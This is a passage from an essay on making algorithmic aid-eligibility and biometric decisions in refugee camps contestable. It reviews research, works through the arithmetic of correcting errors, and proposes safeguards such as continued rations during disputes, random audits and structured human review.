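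Kars Alfrink and colleagues drew on this and other work to develop a design framework with five system features, such as built-in safeguards, and six development practices. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a follow-up that applies the framework, acknowledges that nobody had validated it and that practitioners would need more guidance to use it.

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) compares procedures along two axes, from precise rules to flexible standards and from procedural protection to substantive rights. UNHCR's policy on data complaints is flexible and mostly procedural, since it sets no deadline and gives no right to restored aid. American law on credit card billing disputes, one of the paper's examples, is far more precise. A cardholder may withhold a disputed amount while the card company investigates, and a company that breaks the rules, for example by missing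 the deadline, can lose the right to collect up to $50 of the disputed amount.

These proposals depend on institutions that a refugee cannot use against WFP. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. The interviews were about a system that Amsterdam had designed, but not deployed, to detect illegal holiday lets. Participants wanted help understanding a decision, support in disputing it and a clear answer on who was responsible. Refugees would presumably want the same, but no Dutch court or regulator supervises WFP.

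*Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) is the study that comes closest to conditions in a camp. It draws on conversations with 44 people about land deeds near Chennai, in India, and subsidised housing near Boston, in the United States. No algorithm made the decisions in either place, but the study shows what poor people need to dispute one. A woman near Boston successfully appealed after the housing authority denied her priority status, without understanding why it had turned her down. Her case manager understood the reason and took her through the appeal. In India, charity workers asked officials to sign and date copies of applications so that nobody could later deny receiving them.

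Even these people had more recourse than most refugees. The Indian charity had a lawyer who could go to the state's high court, and its workers could file requests under a freedom of information law. A camp would need a replacement for each, probably in the agency's own procedures.

### Evidence that should change a decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contesting a decision, which means arguing that it was wrong, from "recourse", which takes the decision as correct and tells people what they could change to get a better one, such as paying off a loan. Much of the research on explaining AI serves recourse. Recourse can be useful to a bank's customer but would be perverse for an aid score. Lebanon's formula favoured large families with few working-age men, so accurate advice to a rejected family might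 be that the father should leave.

Their definitions fit an eligibility score well. Let y be 1 if a household is really poor and 0 if it is not. Let x be the true facts about the household, and p(x) the probability that a household with those facts is poor. The agency gives aid if p(x) is above a threshold τ. In practice it knows neither p nor x exactly, so it uses an estimated model p̂ and the recorded facts x̃:

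aid if p̂(x̃) > τ

An eligibility decision can be wrong because the household's record is inaccurate (x̃ differs from x) or because the formula misestimates the probability that such a household is poor (p̂ differs from p). It can also be wrong when the record and the formula are both accurate, because some households whose probability of being poor, p(x), is below the cutoff τ are still poor.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead an organisation to reverse a decision by its own standards: incorrect entries, relevant facts that the model ignored, and disagreement between equally well-supported models. The first two are familiar from the camps, where the ignored fact might be that a shop's customers cannot pay. To find the third, an agency could run several models of similar accuracy and treat a household as undecided if they give different answers.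 Only the agency can produce this evidence, so it would have to run the comparison without waiting for a complaint. It could then ask undecided households for more information before refusing anyone, as Karusala and colleagues suggest for households close to a cut-off. They warn that few people in Boston answered the letters that the housing authority sent before a refusal, so in a camp somebody would have to visit the household.

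How much evidence a person needs depends on the stage of the challenge. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes information sufficient to trigger a review from information sufficient to overturn the decision. A mother who says she has three children, not two, has given the agency enough to open a review, and a midwife's confirmation might be enough to overturn the decision. A help desk that requires a birth certificate before opening a ticket applies the higher standard too early.

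People also need a way to test what the agency tells them. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Claimants who got no evidence about the system won 1 of the 11 cases that had ended, while those with partial access won 56 of 58. This doesn't prove that access causes success, because strong cases probably attract better lawyers and more disclosure, and one researcher coded all the cases. Claimants also lost all six cases against online platforms, despite full access, because American law shields platforms from liability. Immunity would defeat a lawsuit against WFP in the same way.

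Stewart proposes that people should be able to change the inputs and see whether the result changes, without seeing the model. A help desk could do this for the family with the missing child by entering a household of five and checking whether the family qualifies. Unlimited testing would reveal which answers bring aid, so staff could restrict tests to facts the family says are true and somebody can check.

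### The arithmetic of correction

A wrong decision gets corrected through complaints only if every step works:

share of errors corrected = chance of learning the reason × chance of then complaining × chance that someone reviews the complaint × chance that the review puts the error right

Suppose the chances at the four steps are 60%, 40%, 70% and 50%. Then 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.084, so the system corrects 84 of every 1,000 errors, although no single step looks disastrous. The next table shows the effect of changing one step at a time.

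| Step | Chance now | Errors corrected if it rises by 10 points | Errors corrected if it were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the reason | 60% | 98 | 140 |
| Complaining | 40% | 105 | 210 |
| Getting a review | 70% | 96 | 120 |
| Getting the error put right | 50% | 101 | 168 |

The same improvement corrects the most errors at the weakest step, which here is filing a complaint. But perfecting any one step would still leave at least 790 errors uncorrected. Even if every step worked 90% of the time, the system would correct only 656.

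The steps also affect each other. Suppose an agency has refused 10,000 households, 1,000 of them wrongly, and that among households who learn the reason, those rightly refused complain half as often as those wrongly refused. The agency gets 1,320 complaints and has staff to review 924 of them. If a publicity campaign doubles complaints from both groups, the same staff can review only 35% of them, and the system still corrects 84 of the 1,000 errors (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.5). The campaign would not correct more errors unless the agency also hired reviewers or sorted the complaints better.

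Averages can also hide who benefits. Suppose half of the wronged households have a 90% chance of learning the reason and a 70% chance of complaining, while the other half have chances of 30% and 10%. The averages are still 60% and 40%. The system now corrects about 116 errors, but only five of them are in the second group, which probably includes most of the people who cannot read or leave their shelter.

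An agency can skip the first two steps by checking refusals itself. If it visited a third of the 10,000 refused households and corrected half of the errors among them, it would correct 167. At the Lebanon study's $25 a visit, each correction would cost about $500. Reviewing complaints would cost less, at $275 per correction, because people who complain are more likely to have been wrongly refused, but it would miss those who don't complain.

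### Seven requirements

The table lists seven requirements for a system whose decisions refugees could contest. No agency appears to have tested them together, so the argument for them is based on the failures they address.

| Requirement | Case behind it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Aid continues while a dispute is open | Appeals in Kenya's camps, where food stopped before answers came | Rations for people who lose their appeals |
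| The person hears the reason in their own language | Eligibility scores in Jordan, where Fatima got no explanation | Recordings and staff time |
| People can prove who they are without the scanner | Biometric matching in Kenya, where Haroun missed a month's money | Staff time and some collusion |
| The reviewer sees the facts before the machine's output and can overrule it | Eligibility scores in Lebanon, which field staff could not alter | Slower reviews |
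| A missed deadline favours the claimant | Complaints in Cox's Bazar, where many referrals expired unanswered | Some undeserved awards |
| A correction reaches every copy of the record | The Kenyan court case, where citizens cleared by officials stayed on the refugee register | Tracking software and follow-up |
| Someone may complain on another's behalf | Complaints in Cox's Bazar, where few people spoke for anyone outside their household | Brokers and risks to privacy |

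#### Continued aid and deadlines

When a household disputes a decision, the software can mark its record and keep the old ration on the distribution list until a reviewer closes the case. For a family of five receiving $4 per person, this costs $20 a month. If all 1,320 complainants in the example had been receiving that much, a one-month wait would cost $26,400 and a three-month wait $79,200. Delays therefore cost the agency money, which gives it a reason to hire reviewers. It should not try to recover the money from people who complained in good faith and lost, since fear of debt would deter many people with a good case.

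Continuing an earlier ration does not help a newcomer whom the duplicate check has wrongly flagged, because the newcomer has none. Newcomers need a provisional ration, which staff could end once they have compared the two records.

Missing the deadline should have an automatic consequence. If nobody has decided a case after, say, 30 days, the software could award the claimant the disputed ration for three months, after which the agency may review the case again. Too many appeals at once, whether honest or not, could overwhelm the reviewers. Five reviewers who each decide five cases a day can decide 500 in 20 working days, so if all 1,320 complaints came at once, 820 households would receive the ration by default. If the agency announced its decisions in three monthly batches, it would get about 440 complaints a month, which the same team could handle.

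#### Reasons and proof of identity

A spoken reason should begin with the facts on file, such as "Our record says that you are four people and that your husband lives with you." A mother who can't read can correct that statement, but she can do nothing with "your score was too high". The software would store a reason for each refusal, and a recorded message, a helpline operator or a community worker would deliver it. Twelve standard reasons in five languages need only 60 recordings, plus the household's own details. Delivery is the expensive part because staff have to speak to each family where the neighbours cannot hear. The family should also be able to have the reason sent to a helper, because the woman near Boston won through a case manager who understood what she did not.

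When a scan fails, staff could check the person's identity using a card, the photograph on file, questions that only the family could answer, and then two witnesses from other households. Agencies already use some of these methods. According to Caribou, assessment teams interview neighbours and inspect dwellings to check how needy a household is, and some programmes use printed codes or one-time passwords at distribution points. If 1,000 people fail the scan and each check takes ten minutes, staff will spend about 167 hours on the checks. They can avoid repeating the checks every month by marking these people's records to let them use a card from then on.

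Witnesses can lie or take money to vouch for someone, so claimants should choose their own witnesses rather than depend on a block leader, and the agency should record how often each person vouches for others. Documents can be forged too, and Caribou warns that AI now makes convincing forged identity documents cheap to produce. This strengthens the case for combining a document with testimony from people who know its holder.

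#### What the reviewer sees

Under the ICRC's guidance, a reviewer should be able to reach a conclusion without considering what the machine proposed. Software can require reviewers to enter a provisional decision based on the record, the photographs and the person's own statement before it shows them the score or match. Reviewers who then changed their minds would have to write down why, and the agency could count how often they deferred to the machine.

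An eligibility score is harder to review than a biometric match because nobody can tell by looking whether a household spends more than $87 per person. The reviewer could compare the household with a few anonymous households just above and below the cutoff and judge which ones it most resembles. This would take longer than recalculating the score, but recalculating would repeat any mistake in the formula.

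#### Corrections and helpers

Agencies can trace copies of a record only if they log the recipient and date of each transfer. Each correction would then trigger a message to every recipient, and the case would stay open until all of them had confirmed the change and recalculated any ration that depended on it. Without these confirmations, errors can easily persist. If a record exists in four databases and each update independently succeeds 90% of the time, all four will be right in only 66% of cases. The message should contain only the corrected field because it can put people in danger, for example by telling a hostile government where somebody now lives. Sharing fewer copies would be safer and cheaper.

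Some people will not complain even with help. The woman near Boston, an immigrant from El Salvador, said she would not appeal again because she didn't want to bother anybody. In one Indian village, residents said a local leader had moved them down the housing list because they had not supported him in an election. A relative, charity or neighbour should therefore be able to file a complaint for someone, with that person's spoken permission. Lyons and colleagues' study also includes submissions in favour of collective claims, so that one complaint could cover everyone harmed by the same rule.

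Anyone who helps a family complain should get a dated receipt, which proves the complaint exists and starts the deadline. The helper should see the reason for the decision but not the family's address, since a violent husband could pose as a helper. Brokers may charge for this help, as Umme Salema found in the registration queue, so staff should tell the family directly that complaining is free.

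### Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

The evidence on human reviewers is mixed and comes from outside humanitarian aid. One of the studies that Karusala and colleagues cite, by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), looked at an American child-protection hotline where software gave staff a risk score for each call. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score on the screen was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against other information about the family.

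The online magazine essay *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* (Psyche) argues that adding human review even to a simple algorithmic tool tends to produce more mistakes. This can easily happen when most of the decisions under review are right. Suppose reviewers reverse half of the wrong refusals they see and 10% of the right ones. If they check 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong, they fix 50 errors and create 90. If they instead check 1,000 appeals, of which 600 are justified (about the rate in Mauritania), they fix 300 errors and create 40.

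Review works best when somebody has reason to doubt a decision and the reviewer has facts that the machine lacked. A wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong award, as critics of Kenya's food categories argued. The appeal success rates in Rwanda and Mauritania don't show how many justified appeals reviewers rejected.

Several European texts on data protection warn against assuming that a human reviewer is a safeguard. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that oversight can fail, or make matters worse, unless organisations continually assess whether it works. The Spanish data protection authority's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* recommends examining a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. Vinck and Pham, co-founders of the survey tool KoboToolbox, apply the same concern to aid in *Humanitarian artificial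 intelligence begins before the model*. They cite the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* to argue that oversight can become merely symbolic when staff defer to a system or have no real ability to challenge it.

An agency can measure how often reviewers catch wrong refusals by mixing cases with known answers into their normal work. If it plants 100 wrong refusals and reviewers catch 60, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Planting correct refusals too would show how often reviewers wrongly overturn them.

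### Why complaints need random audits

An automated system can run unchanged for years even when people win appeals against its decisions. Lyons and colleagues describe Australia's robo-debt scheme, which for four years matched welfare payments against tax returns and automatically sent people demands to repay supposed debts. The letters pressed people to prove they owed nothing, although the law put the burden of proof on the government. A tribunal overturned some debts on grounds that applied to the whole system, but the government kept using it and many people never appealed. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refund the money only after a class action.

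Visits to a random sample of refused households would show an agency how many errors its complaints miss. The margin of error for a sample of n cases is roughly

± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of refusals that turn out to be wrong. The margin is widest when p is 50%, and 400 cases then give about ±5 points. If 10% are wrong, the margin is about ±3 points. The size of the camp hardly matters, so 400 cases serve for 20,000 refusals about as well as for 200,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many visits.

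In the example with 10,000 refusals, if 10% of the audited refusals were wrong, the agency could estimate that it had made between about 700 and 1,300 errors in total. Since the complaint system had corrected 84, the agency would be fixing between about 6% and 12% of its errors, which it could not have calculated from complaints alone.

A single sample can still give imprecise results for a small group. If 40 of the 400 households consist of an old person living alone, the margin of error for that group may be as wide as ±15 points, so an agency worried about failed fingerprints among old people should sample more of them. It should also choose households by lottery, since field staff might otherwise pick those close to the road, and people who did not make the original decisions should do the visits. The audit has to include households with no category, which made up one in nine in Kenya,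 but it will miss people who never registered.

The agency should restore aid to every household it finds was wrongly refused, and decide in advance what result would make it redo the whole list. WFP's 15% rule in Ethiopia works this way. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, found in a work cited by Lyons and colleagues that governments had pointed to their appeals process as a reason to resist reform. Publishing the results would also answer this complaint.

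### Objections

The first worry is fraud, because continuing rations during appeals would attract baseless claims. Quick answers keep down the cost of each one. An agency can also limit each household to one continued ration per decision and audit a sample of successful claims as well as refusals. Logging which staff member approved each exception would provide the monitoring WFP's auditors wanted without stopping honest staff from making exceptions.

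These safeguards cost a moderate amount compared with what agencies save by refusing people. In the example, reviewing all 1,320 complaints at $25 each costs $33,000, continuing rations for a month costs $26,400 and an audit costs $10,000, about $69,000 in total. Refusing 10,000 families $20 a month saves $2.4 million a year, so the safeguards would take about 3% of the saving. Software, training and telling people the reasons for decisions would add to this, perhaps considerably in the first year. If an agency can't afford these costs, it probably can't afford to sort households fairly either, which strengthens the case for equal rations.

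Delay is a more serious objection in a sudden emergency, when people could die if an agency checks anything before distributing food. But the requirements apply to decisions to refuse or reduce aid, so an agency can give all new arrivals the same ration for the first weeks and begin sorting them by eligibility when it has staff to hear disputes.

Making decisions contestable does not increase the food available, so an agency with a fixed budget still needs a reserve for successful appeals, as UNHCR and WFP advise. The agency can estimate how large that reserve should be by planting test cases and auditing refusals. A contestable system will still turn away hungry people whose records are correct, and an agency misuses its appeals process if it cites that process in reply to them.

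### AI systems that decide benefits elsewhere

Most of the requirements carry over to welfare offices in richer countries. Continued payment, a deadline with consequences, corrections that follow the data wherever it is shared, and random audits would all have helped the Australians who received false debts. Helpers and spoken reasons for decisions matter in these offices too. The housing authority near Boston sent its messages by certified post and gave people about ten days to answer, though some applicants had no stable address or did not read English. One woman who had checked on her application for about a decade learned that her name was no longer on the waiting list, and the staff told her to reapply.

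Proof of identity through witnesses is less important where almost everyone has papers, though it still matters for homeless people and wherever people must pass a fingerprint check to get benefits. The fixed budget is also often less of a problem, because if the law entitles everyone who qualifies to a payment, the treasury covers a successful appeal without reducing anyone else's payment. Claimants can also go to court, which gives agencies a stronger reason to settle good cases early.

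The rule that a reviewer should see the facts first is becoming harder to follow as staff use AI for more of their ordinary work. Vinck and Pham cite a 2025 survey of 2,539 people across the humanitarian sector, in which 93% had used AI tools but only 22% said their organisation had a formal policy on them. KoboToolbox can now transcribe, translate and analyse recorded answers. If a caseworker relies on an AI summary of those answers, the model's output determines which facts the reviewer sees, even though a person makes the final decision. An agency that uses these tools should keep the original recording and let the reviewer and the claimant play it back, whether in a camp or a city welfare office.
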